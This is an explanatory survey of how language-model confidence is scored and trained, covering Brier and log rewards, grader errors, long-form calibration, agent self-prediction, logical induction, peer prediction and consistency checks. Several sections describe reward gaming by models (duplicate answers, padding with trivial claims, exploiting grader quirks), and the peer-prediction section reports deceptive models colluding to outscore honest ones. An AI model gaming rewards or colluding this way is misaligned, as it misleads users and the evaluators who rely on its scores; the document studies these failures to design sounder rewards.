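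They then trained Qwen3-8B on three different rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average Brier reward was negative, worse than if it had stated 0% every time. The single-guess reward above, which they call "Brier only", improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. Adding another point for a right answer cut this to about 4% and raised accuracy further, with an equally good Brier reward.

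A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.0025 under the single-guess reward, barely more than the zero for "Unknown", but 0.0525 with the extra point.

The final model also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions. On 302 free-text questions about events from May to August 2025, it had a better Brier reward than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size, though some larger models were more accurate. Its calibration improved on general tests such as SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro.

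In a smaller comparison, training on 20,000 free-text questions raised the model's average Brier reward on free-text questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that reasons badly still gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, which makes the reward noisy. However, training on free-text questions alone didn't improve results on yes-or-no questions.

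### Listing the same answer twice

An answerer that can list several answers may increase its expected reward by listing the same answer in different words. Suppose the grader checks each entry separately and credits every wording of the right answer. An answerer that gives Paris a probability of p = 0.6 can list both "Paris" and "the French capital" at 0.6. Each entry has an expected reward of p² = 0.36, so listing both raises the total to 2p² = 0.72.

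Limiting the total probability to 1 doesn't solve this. If the answerer lists n wordings with a probability of 1/n each, its expected reward is 2p − 1/n. Ten wordings of "Paris" at 0.1 each would then earn 1.10 on average, three times the honest reward, while implying that Paris is certain.

Merging entries with the same meaning does solve the problem. The scorer adds up the probabilities of all wordings of an answer before squaring. The two entries of 0.6 become a single entry of 1.2, whose expected reward is 2 × 0.6 × 1.2 − 1.2² = 0. Splitting an honest 0.6 into two entries of 0.3 doesn't change the expected reward.

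Merging requires a reliable judge of meaning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used simpler rules. The model received no reward if two of its answers had the same text after normalisation removed superficial differences. On questions with only one right answer, it also lost its separate reward for following the required format if its confidences added up to more than 1.

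A text comparison would count "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different answers. Puri and colleagues' medical grader accepted only exact matches with the listed diagnoses, so a synonym missing from the list would earn no extra credit. However, a correct diagnosis under an unlisted name also counted as wrong.

### Training a model to give three answers

Puri and colleagues gave one point for each right answer and subtracted the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, an honest entry with chance p adds

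p − p(1 − p)/3 = (2p + p²)/3.

A 10% candidate is therefore worth 0.07, compared with 0.01 under the multi-answer Brier reward, so the incentive to include unlikely answers is stronger.

They trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks. The first was medical diagnosis, where several diagnoses could count as right. The second was answering HotpotQA questions, which had one right answer each, with some of the evidence removed as in Damani and colleagues' experiment. The third was writing short programs. They compared the model with one that was trained to give a single answer and confidence and was run three times per question.

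| Task | Answers trained for | Average number right out of three | Top answer right | ECE of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | Three | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| Incomplete evidence | One | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| Incomplete evidence | Three | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Code | One | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Code | Three | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

The model trained to give three answers found more right answers on every task and used less than half as much text as three separate runs. But on diagnosis, its top answer was right 12 percentage points less often, so a user who will act on a single diagnosis would be better off with the single-answer model.

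The format may be part of the cause. When Puri and colleagues prompted the single-answer model for three diagnoses without retraining it, its top answer was right only 32% of the time. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it doesn't train the model to put the best one first.

On the incomplete-evidence questions, the confidences were too high because the model tended to make them add up to 1. The right answer was among the three answers less than 30% of the time, so a calibrated total would usually have been far lower. The rules allowed lower totals, but the model didn't learn to give them during training.

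Including an explicit entry for all other answers can help. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all plausible answers plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. During training, the reward was −1 for any other total. On free-text questions, a small Qwen model trained this way had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the same model trained to state one confidence. Accuracy was about the same.

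Most of the benefit appeared before any training. With instructions alone, listing the answers lowered the small model's ECE from 0.63 to 0.33 and GPT-4.1's from 0.28 to 0.10. Without the "None of the above" entry, the lower figures rose to 0.50 and 0.13. Mathematics was an exception, because asking for a list lowered the small model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 73% to 67%, though training recovered the loss. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because step-by-step calculation leads to one result and offers few natural alternatives.

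### Estimating probabilities by sampling

A developer can also get several answers with probabilities by asking a model the same question many times and grouping the responses that give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Using every group's share gives a probability for each answer, which the multi-answer Brier reward can score.

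The usual way to form the groups is two-way entailment. A program puts two responses together if each implies the other, given the question. It compares each new response with the existing groups and starts a new one if none matches. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, added up the probabilities of the responses in each group and computed semantic entropy, which is

−(sum of p ln p over the groups).

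Semantic entropy is zero when every response means the same thing and rises as the responses spread over more meanings. Suppose six of ten responses mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Marseille. With these shares as probabilities, the entropy is 0.90. If the six Paris responses used two wordings, three responses each, and the program treated the wordings as different answers, the entropy would be 1.31, although the model would be no less certain about the city.

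Two-way entailment often separates answers that should count as the same. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct accounts of heating ice that fail the test because they give the information in a different order. An extra correct detail can also make answers fail. The paper proposes measuring how similar responses are instead of requiring strict equivalence. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic groupings scored about 0.6 to 0.9 on measures of agreement with human groupings, where 1 is a perfect match.

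Sampling also assigns no probability to answers that never came up, because the shares of the sampled answers always add up to 1. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten responses. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) addresses this with an entropy estimate that accounts for meanings not yet seen. Such corrections don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as Huang and colleagues found with obscure facts.

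### When the grader is wrong

Every method in this section needs a grader to decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues made this easier by choosing questions with short, definite answers, usually one to three words long. They used one language model as the grader in training and another in testing, so that the trained model couldn't raise its test score by exploiting the first grader's quirks. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers.

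Grading errors that don't depend on the wording of an answer can still bias its confidence. Suppose the grader accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones. It then marks an answer with chance p of being right as correct with probability

a + (1 − a − b)p.

Under a proper score, the best confidence to state is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. If a grader rejects 42% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, an answerer that is 80% sure its answer is right does best by stating 46% (0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46).

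A correctness reward is less sensitive to such errors. They shrink the difference in reward between right and wrong answers by the factor 1 − a − b, but the most probable answer remains the best choice as long as this factor is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes these random errors from systematic ones, which depend on something in the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so these errors can change which answers it gives.

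The 42% comes from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, in which Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied exact matching against a list of reference answers. Exact matching missed 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. They used exact-match grades to choose between ways of adjusting two models' stated confidence. Compared with leaving the confidence alone, the chosen adjustments lowered the Brier loss by 0.239 when the answers were graded by exact matching, but raised it by 0.103 when humans graded the same answers.

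In one case, the model gave a correct answer with 100% confidence, and an adjustment lowered the confidence to 72%. When the answer is graded correctly, its Brier loss is 0 before the adjustment and 0.08 after it. Exact matching marked the answer wrong, so the losses became 1 and 0.52, and the adjustment looked like a large improvement. If a user had accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen adjustments would have screened out 57 more correct answers per 100 but only 8 more wrong ones. In a second test on new questions, the chosen adjustment was worse by only 0.017, which could have been chance.

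Language models grade answers better than exact matching does, but a model given only the reference list can reject correct answers that the list omits. When Feng and colleagues had such a model grade 624 answers, it wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted 5. They built a grader that first checks the reference list and, if nothing matches, consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The program that writes the note is given only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence the note.

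On new answers, the strict yes-or-no grader misgraded 20% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, while the new grader misgraded about 8% and 7%. By the formula above, an answerer that is 80% sure would do best by stating about 65% under the first grader and 75% under the second. The strict grader was still more accurate on answers that the dataset labeled correct.

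## How can the uncertainty in a long written answer be scored?

A short biography may make twenty claims, and no single number describes how likely it is to be right. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and errors are independent, the biography has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes, yet most readers would call it accurate. Some claims also matter more than others, depending on what the reader wants to know. Writers often express doubt in words such as "probably", which a scoring rule can't use until someone turns them into numbers.

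The probabilities a model assigns to its own words are a poor measure of uncertainty in a long answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper, found that the calibration error of these probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start of long answers to above 0.5 near the end.

### Scoring what a reader concludes

In *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed scoring the beliefs that a text gives its reader. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions after reading its text. They justify this with Zhao and colleagues' work on decision calibration, which links calibrated forecasts to good decisions.

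Each round of training has four steps:

1. A language model turns a trivia question with a known answer into an open request, such as one for a paragraph on the famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard ship.
2. The model in training writes the paragraph, including statements of confidence.
3. A reader sees the paragraph and the original question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
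4. The reward is the log score of the reader's probabilities. If the reader gives *Treasure Island* 60%, the reward is ln 0.6.

Human readers would be too slow and expensive for training, so two language models replace them. One lists the answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so a paragraph could get a perfect score by leading the second model to give every answer 100%. Band and colleagues therefore subtract from the score λ times the gap between the total and 1, with λ above 1. Doubling a set of probabilities that add up to 1 then raises the score by ln 2, or about 0.69, but incurs a penalty of λ.

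Before starting reinforcement learning, they had to teach their model, Llama 2 7B, to express doubt. They sampled many paragraphs for each request and had Claude 2 merge them into one that stated each claim with confidence based on how often it appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs. For comparison, they trained another copy to give correct answers, with no reward for expressing doubt. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

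| Training | TriviaQA, simulated reader | TriviaQA, human readers | Science exam questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.3%, 0.37 | 59.6%, 0.40 | 56.1%, 0.44 | 39.9%, 0.60 |
| Merged paragraphs only | 61.0%, 0.17 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 44.5%, 0.30 |
| Merged paragraphs, then reader's log score | 64.7%, 0.11 | 60.1%, 0.12 | 56.9%, 0.21 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

In the first row, the ECE is almost exactly the error rate because readers took nearly everything as certain. Most of the improvement therefore came from expressing any doubt at all. The scoring rule itself accounts for the difference between the last two rows, which is smaller but appears in every column.

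Band and colleagues scored the model's biographies claim by claim against Wikipedia. The model had no training on biographies, but its expected calibration error of 0.27 is still large. GPT-4 without special instructions did no better, at 0.28. Band and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

Others have scored text by first turning it into numbers. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) did this for peer grading, scoring a written review on one dimension at a time against a ground-truth text. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) uses a similar method.

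### Confidence for every claim

Training needs no reader if the model states its confidence as a number after each sentence. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to do this on a scale from 0 to 10. A fact-checking model rates each sentence's accuracy on the same scale, and the reward includes the average log score over the sentences. On biographies, which were not in the training data, the calibration error was 0.11, compared with 0.26 for a model trained only to imitate examples with accurate ratings.

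The untrained model is another example of why calibration is not enough. On the training topics, its calibration error was only 0.06, but the correlation between its confidence and the accuracy of its sentences was just 0.09. Training raised the correlation to about 0.6.

The log score alone would give full marks to a false sentence with a confidence of 0, just as the Brier score alone rewards a short answer left blank. Zhang and colleagues added a reward for informativeness and found that answers stayed as long and as accurate as before.

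Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, tried to reward correctness and calibration together. A claim with stated confidence p earned

z + 1 − (z − p)² − ε,

where z is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. A similar reward had worked for Damani and colleagues on short answers, but here about 95% of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Liu and Wang give two reasons. As the model learns to make mostly true claims, high confidence is usually right. Their training method also compares whole answers that make different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims were true and reveal little about calibration.

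They then trained the two skills separately. First, another language model corrected the confidence in each answer without changing the claims, and the model was trained to prefer the corrected version. They then improved the claims with a reward of z − ε per claim, excluding the confidence numbers from the updates. With ε at 0.6, a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true.

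On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, separate training scored 0.667 at telling true claims from false ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Joint training scored 0.61 to 0.62. But one joint run had a lower (better) Brier loss than separate training, 0.181 against 0.195, and its accuracy was only about one point lower. The argument for separate training therefore depends on how well its confidence scores rank true claims above false ones.

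### Padding an answer with safe claims

Scoring each claim separately lets the model choose what it is scored on. Suppose it makes three useful claims about an engineer and honestly states their chances of being true as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Under correctness plus Brier, a claim with an honestly stated chance p earns p² on average, so these claims earn 0.81, 0.36 and 0.25. The model can raise its average by adding that the engineer was born, had a job and knew other people, since each of these claims earns 1.

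Now suppose a reader must use the answer to respond to three fixed questions, one about each useful fact. The same reward applies to each response, and a question that the answer doesn't help with earns 0.

| Answer | Average over claims | Average over three fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three useful claims | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Three useful and three trivial claims | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Most certain useful claim and three trivial claims | 0.95 | 0.27 |
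| Three trivial claims | 1.00 | 0 |

When a long answer is scored on a fixed set of questions, padding doesn't raise the score, and leaving out a doubtful but useful claim lowers it. Developers can also give the most important facts more weight by asking more questions about them.

The questions have to be well chosen, though. A false statement isn't penalized if no question touches on it, and a model that can guess the questions can neglect everything else. The question is easy to guess from the request about the barrel of apples but not from a request for a biography, so the partial success on biographies suggests that the model had learned more than how to hedge one expected answer.

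A fixed penalty per claim doesn't stop padding by itself. With the penalty ε at 0.6, a claim that is certain to be true still adds 0.4 under Liu and Wang's reward for correctness. Their joint reward would encourage padding more, because a claim with honestly stated confidence p adds 0.4 + p² on average. Even a claim that is certain to be false would add 0.4 if the model gave it 0% confidence. Liu and Wang therefore also check whether answers are relevant, and give −1 to any answer that fails.

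The usual measure of accuracy in long answers is factual precision, the share of claims that a checker can verify. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that padding easily inflates it. Models trained to produce obvious or repetitive statements scored over 80%. To correct for this, they keep only claims that don't imply one another and weight each by −ln P, where P is the claim's probability given only trivial facts about the subject. A claim with a P of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11, while one with a P of 0.01 gets 4.6.

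Ordinary training can also lead to padding. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only precision raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. Some of the added facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all the gain in precision.

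Models can also keep their accuracy high by writing less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training for accuracy consistently reduced the number of claims per answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated one published training method on a smaller budget. Precision rose by only about a tenth as much as originally reported, and the answers became less detailed.

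### What do readers take "probably" to mean?

A reward based on a reader's probabilities teaches the model how that reader interprets words. If the reader in training takes "probably" to mean 90%, the model does best by writing "probably" when a claim has a 90% chance of being true. A person who takes the word to mean 60% will underrate those claims, which adds 0.09 to that person's average Brier loss on them.

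Band and colleagues' results with human readers closely matched those with simulated ones, but many of their model's statements gave percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. For vaguer phrases in the biographies, they gave Claude 2 a short list of phrases with their usual numerical meanings, taken from a 1990 study of people. They leave open how closely people and models agree on ambiguous wording.

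Models seem to interpret probability words much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models' interpretations with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order, and their interpretations of the most extreme words largely matched people's. They varied most on "possible", which people also interpret in very different ways.

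A model's own use of these words can badly mislead a reader who relies on their ordinary meanings. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) estimated the probability that each phrase conveyed when a given model used it. On science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" corresponded to 36% and its "I think" to 71%. On medical questions, GPT-3.5's "likely" corresponded to 99.7% and its "highly likely" to 0.8%. These extreme figures may come from phrases that the models rarely used.

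### Confidence during a long task

An AI agent that searches the web or uses other tools may take dozens of steps to produce an answer, and its chance of success changes along the way. Scoring whether each step was correct doesn't measure that chance because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent can retry after a failed step and still complete the task.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, instead ask the agent at every step for the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed. They score all these probabilities against the final outcome:

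total score = sum over steps t of w(t) × S(F(t), Y).

Here F(t) is the probability of success stated at step t, Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, S is any strictly proper score, and w(t) is a positive weight fixed in advance. Stating the true probability of success, given everything that has happened by step t, maximises the expected value of that step's term. Doing so at every step therefore maximises the expected total. This holds however the reports depend on each other, because the argument applies to each step separately.

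Scoring only the average of the stated probabilities would encourage lying. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 at the first step, then moves to either 0.8 or 0.2 at the second. If it rises to 0.8, an honest agent's average is 0.65, but an agent that states 1 at the second step gets an average of 0.75. This is closer to the true 0.8 and lowers the expected Brier loss from 0.1825 to 0.1625.

The requirement that weights be fixed in advance is easy to violate. Raghu and colleagues give early steps more weight, but the weights depend on each run's actual length. Suppose successful runs take two steps and failed runs take three. The first step's weight is then 2/3 after a success and 1/2 after a failure, so an agent with an even chance of success does best by stating about 57%. The proof covers runs of a fixed length, where the weights can't depend on the outcome.

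In a test of the score on 201 customer-service tasks, nearly all of Gemma 4 31B's stated confidences were 90%, 95% or 100%. Rescaling them improved the average log score by 5.67, but changed the measure of how well they separated successes from failures by only 0.01. The rescaled confidences scored just 0.008 better than stating the base rate every time, so the original numbers contained almost no information about which tasks would succeed.

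Some runs hit a step limit before they succeed or fail. In principle, the score for such a run should average the scores for success and failure, weighted by the chance of each from that point. When those chances are unknown, Raghu and colleagues count the run as a failure, which rewards the agent for predicting whether it will succeed within the limit. On a simulated shopping site, 145 of 308 usable runs hit the limit. Including them raised the average log score from −0.82 to −0.66, although the agent had not improved. Its rescaled confidence was mostly low, so counting more runs as failures made its predictions look more accurate.

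An agent's confidence early in a long research task may be a poor predictor of success. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five models and found that confidence at the last step separated successes from failures well, scoring 0.85 on average, but confidence halfway through scored no more than 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the first did little to predict the result. An honest agent might therefore be unable to predict its success much better than the base rate early on. Li and colleagues also found that restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening midway.

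Training can make early confidence better calibrated on simpler tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for completing household tasks in a text game and for correctly predicting at each step whether it would succeed. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not drop. The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

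In a separate test on recorded shopping runs, Hathidara found that six confidence rewards, including an improper one based on the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, gave similar results. But the test measured only how well confidence ranked the steps of successful runs above those of failed ones, so it could have missed the exaggeration that the absolute-difference reward encourages.

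## How are questions scored that are not forecasts or never resolve?

Scoring rules developed alongside weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next day. Many of the questions people ask are different. Some have answers that are already fixed. A grader can look up the year a bridge opened, but finding out whether a mathematical statement is true may take more computation than anyone has. The answer to a question about the climate in 2100 will come too late to train on, and some questions will never be answered.

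### Probabilities on settled facts

A 70% chance that a bridge opened in 1932 describes the answerer's information about the bridge, which either opened that year or didn't. Suppose an answerer half-remembers the opening dates of 1,000 bridges, 700 of them correctly, and can't tell which. It has to give every date the same probability, and its average Brier loss is lowest if that probability is 70%. The proof that honest reporting minimizes expected loss requires only that the answerer not know the outcome when it reports, so it applies to past events as well as future ones. Most of the training and test questions in earlier sections, such as those in HotpotQA and SimpleQA, are about settled facts.

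### Probabilities on unproved mathematics

Mathematical questions are harder to handle, because a reasoner can be unsure of something that already follows from what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, which calculation alone can settle. The standard laws of probability don't allow doubt about such a claim if it is true, so only a reasoner who knew every theorem could obey them. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

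A proper score doesn't require this. About a tenth of the digits too far along for a reasoner to calculate are 7s, so the reasoner does best by giving each digit a 10% chance of being a 7, for an average Brier loss of 0.09. A reasoner who can calculate the digits states 0% or 100% and has a loss of 0. The score therefore rewards both working out the answer and being honest about not having done so.

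This works well because digits come in large batches of similar claims, but most conjectures don't. Logical induction is the fullest theory of what probabilities conjectures should have. It treats probabilities as prices: a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. A slow process proves one theorem after another, and the reasoner sets new prices every day. Traders buy and sell at those prices, using any strategy a computer can work out reasonably fast (in time that grows polynomially with the number of days). Logical induction guarantees that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

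A reasoner who priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would violate this guarantee. A trader could buy a share every day, risking a fixed sum until the proof appeared and making a certain profit of 50 cents on every share after that. The guarantee also covers statements that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose it is proved that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved or refuted by itself. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are together worth at least $10.

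Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. Their method relies on traders responding smoothly to prices, so a trader who would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60 must do neither at some price in between. Each day the program combines more of the possible traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade.

Such a program eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit is a 7, as long as no fast method predicts the digits. If a quick procedure lists true statements whose proofs keep getting longer, the program also comes to assign each new statement a high probability well before its proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results.

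Calibration holds in the long run only where the share of true statements converges. For example, statements might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, with each block entirely true or entirely false depending on whether some distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every statement a probability of 50%. But just after a long true block, nearly all of those statements have turned out true, so the reasoner looks badly calibrated.

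The theory gives no useful limit on how long this learning takes, and its inventors call the program impractical. Developers who want calibrated confidence on mathematics still have to train on problems whose answers a grader can check.

### Scoring one report against another

When no answer will arrive in time, a scorer can compare one person's report with someone else's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. Neyman illustrates it with a teacher who has no time to mark homework and asks the students to mark each other's.

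Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two observers each get a private hint that is right 80% of the time. One of them sees "yes". The claim is then true with probability 0.8, and the chance that the other observer also saw "yes" is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The scorer treats a report of "yes" as a 68% forecast that the other observer will say "yes", and a report of "no" as a 32% forecast. It grades the forecast with the log score. For an observer who saw "yes", the expected scores are:

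| What the other observer does | Score for saying "yes" | Score for saying "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | −0.63 | −0.90 |
| Always says "yes" | −0.39 | −1.14 |
| Always reports the opposite of the hint | −0.90 | −0.63 |

If one observer is honest, the other does best by being honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium. Both observers always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium, and it gives them higher scores while revealing nothing. If both always lie, they score the same as if both were honest. The scorer also has to know the even odds and the 80% to turn reports into forecasts.

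One repair is to score a report only by how much it improves the scorer's forecast of the other observer's report. Without any report, the forecast is 50% and its log score is −0.69. Honest observers improve on that by 0.07 on average. If both observers always say "yes" and the scorer has noticed, the forecast is already 100%, so their reports add nothing. But if the scorer hasn't noticed and still starts from 50%, they gain 0.31.

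Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and "surprisingly popular" answers, meaning those that more people give than the group predicted. If a large group gets the same 80% hints and the claim is true, 80% answer "yes". People who saw "yes" predict that 68% will answer "yes", and those who saw "no" predict 32%. The average prediction is about 61%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular.

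The surprisingly popular answer can belong to a minority. Suppose 90% of people would get a hint pointing to "yes" if a claim were true, and 60% would get it if the claim were false. Starting from even odds, people with that hint predict that 78% will say "yes", and the rest predict 66%. If the claim is false, 60% say "yes", but the average prediction is 73%. "No" gets 40% instead of the predicted 27% and wins, although most people were misled. Prelec proved that truth-telling is an equilibrium here too. The argument depends on people drawing correct conclusions about others from their own hint, which is demanding for a person or a language model.

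### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used the version that rewards improved forecasts. A separate model assigns a probability to one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The model that wrote the second answer is scored by the rise in the log of that probability. They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models start from the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives the answering models higher scores. Honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when the models' beliefs differ, provided the pool of models is large and varied enough.

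To test this as a training reward, they first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. This second step recovered most of the accuracy lost in the first, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Direct judging of the answers by a model with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

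The score is much weaker as a test of whether a single answer is correct. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one. They suggest that small experts work better because they depend more on the answer they read, while a large expert can often work out the answer alone. Average scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and inversely in general knowledge (−0.56).

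Collusion has also succeeded in experiments. With one 7-billion-parameter expert and four copies of Llama, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. Collusion worked less well when the expert was smaller. All the questions had known answers, which the researchers hid during training and used afterwards to check the results, so any claim about how well the method works on questions that nobody can check is an extrapolation.

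### Consistency checks

A scorer can also check a single answerer's reports against each other. If an answerer gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the answerer loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that probabilities are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a scorer can check this from the stated probabilities alone, without waiting for any outcome.

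Inconsistency always adds avoidable loss under the Brier score. Giving 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation produces a total loss of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Changing both to 0.5 reduces the loss to 0.50. Inconsistency can also reveal miscalibration without anyone knowing which statements are true. Exactly half of all the statements in such pairs are true, so an answerer that gives 0.6 to every one is off by 0.1. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) derives more general lower limits on calibration error. For a perfectly consistent answerer the limit is zero, which leaves its actual calibration error unknown.

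*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared ten consistency checks with models' Brier losses on resolved questions. The most informative check tested whether the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, equals the probability of both. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier loss across models. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 had a correlation of 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles.

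An answerer that says 50% to everything passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may be part of why the conditional check is more informative, though better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, and the comparison covered only a few models.

Forcing a model to be consistent helped less than these correlations suggest. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions, the forecasts did better on the consistency check used for the adjustment but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The group has also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, to compare forecasters before then.

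In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for probabilities of events based on stock returns and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those probabilities. They found substantial inconsistency, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the inconsistency ten times worse.

Pretraining may cause some of the inconsistency between a model's answers to the same question in different wording. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a body of text by two writers, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. If each writes in a recognisable style three-quarters of the time and in the other's style otherwise, the best next-word predictor gives the claim 75% in one style and 25% in the other. Those probabilities are right for predicting the text, but if the styles are two ways for a user to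 ask the same question, a trader can buy a bet on the claim at 25 cents, sell it at 75 and keep 50 cents whether or not the claim is true.

### Consistent but false answers

An answerer that assigns 99% to a false claim and 1% to its negation is perfectly consistent, but its total Brier loss on the pair is 1.96 out of a possible 2. An answerer that assigns 20% to the claim and 90% to its negation is open to a Dutch book, because the probabilities sum to 110%, but it loses only 0.05.

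Training a model to be consistent can make its answers consistent but false. Dragonevskiy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee from its answers. The median profit on claims paired with their negations fell from 0.24 to 0.003 per unit staked, but in two of the four runs the answers stopped tracking the truth. Collapsed models either gave every claim a probability of 50% or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the facts.

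Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly fixed this. Eight of ten runs were stable, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training without a consistency penalty. Training was less reliable for a model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four fell to 51% accuracy. Before this training, the larger model already looked almost perfectly consistent within a single question format, partly because it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 1.

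Consistency can draw out knowledge a model already has. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label claims as true or false without an answer key. Their program searches for labels the model can predict well from one another, as measured by the log score. It also enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be right. Without these rules, labelling every claim "true" would score well. Models trained on the resulting labels did about as well as models trained on the correct labels, on common misconceptions and on school mathematics.

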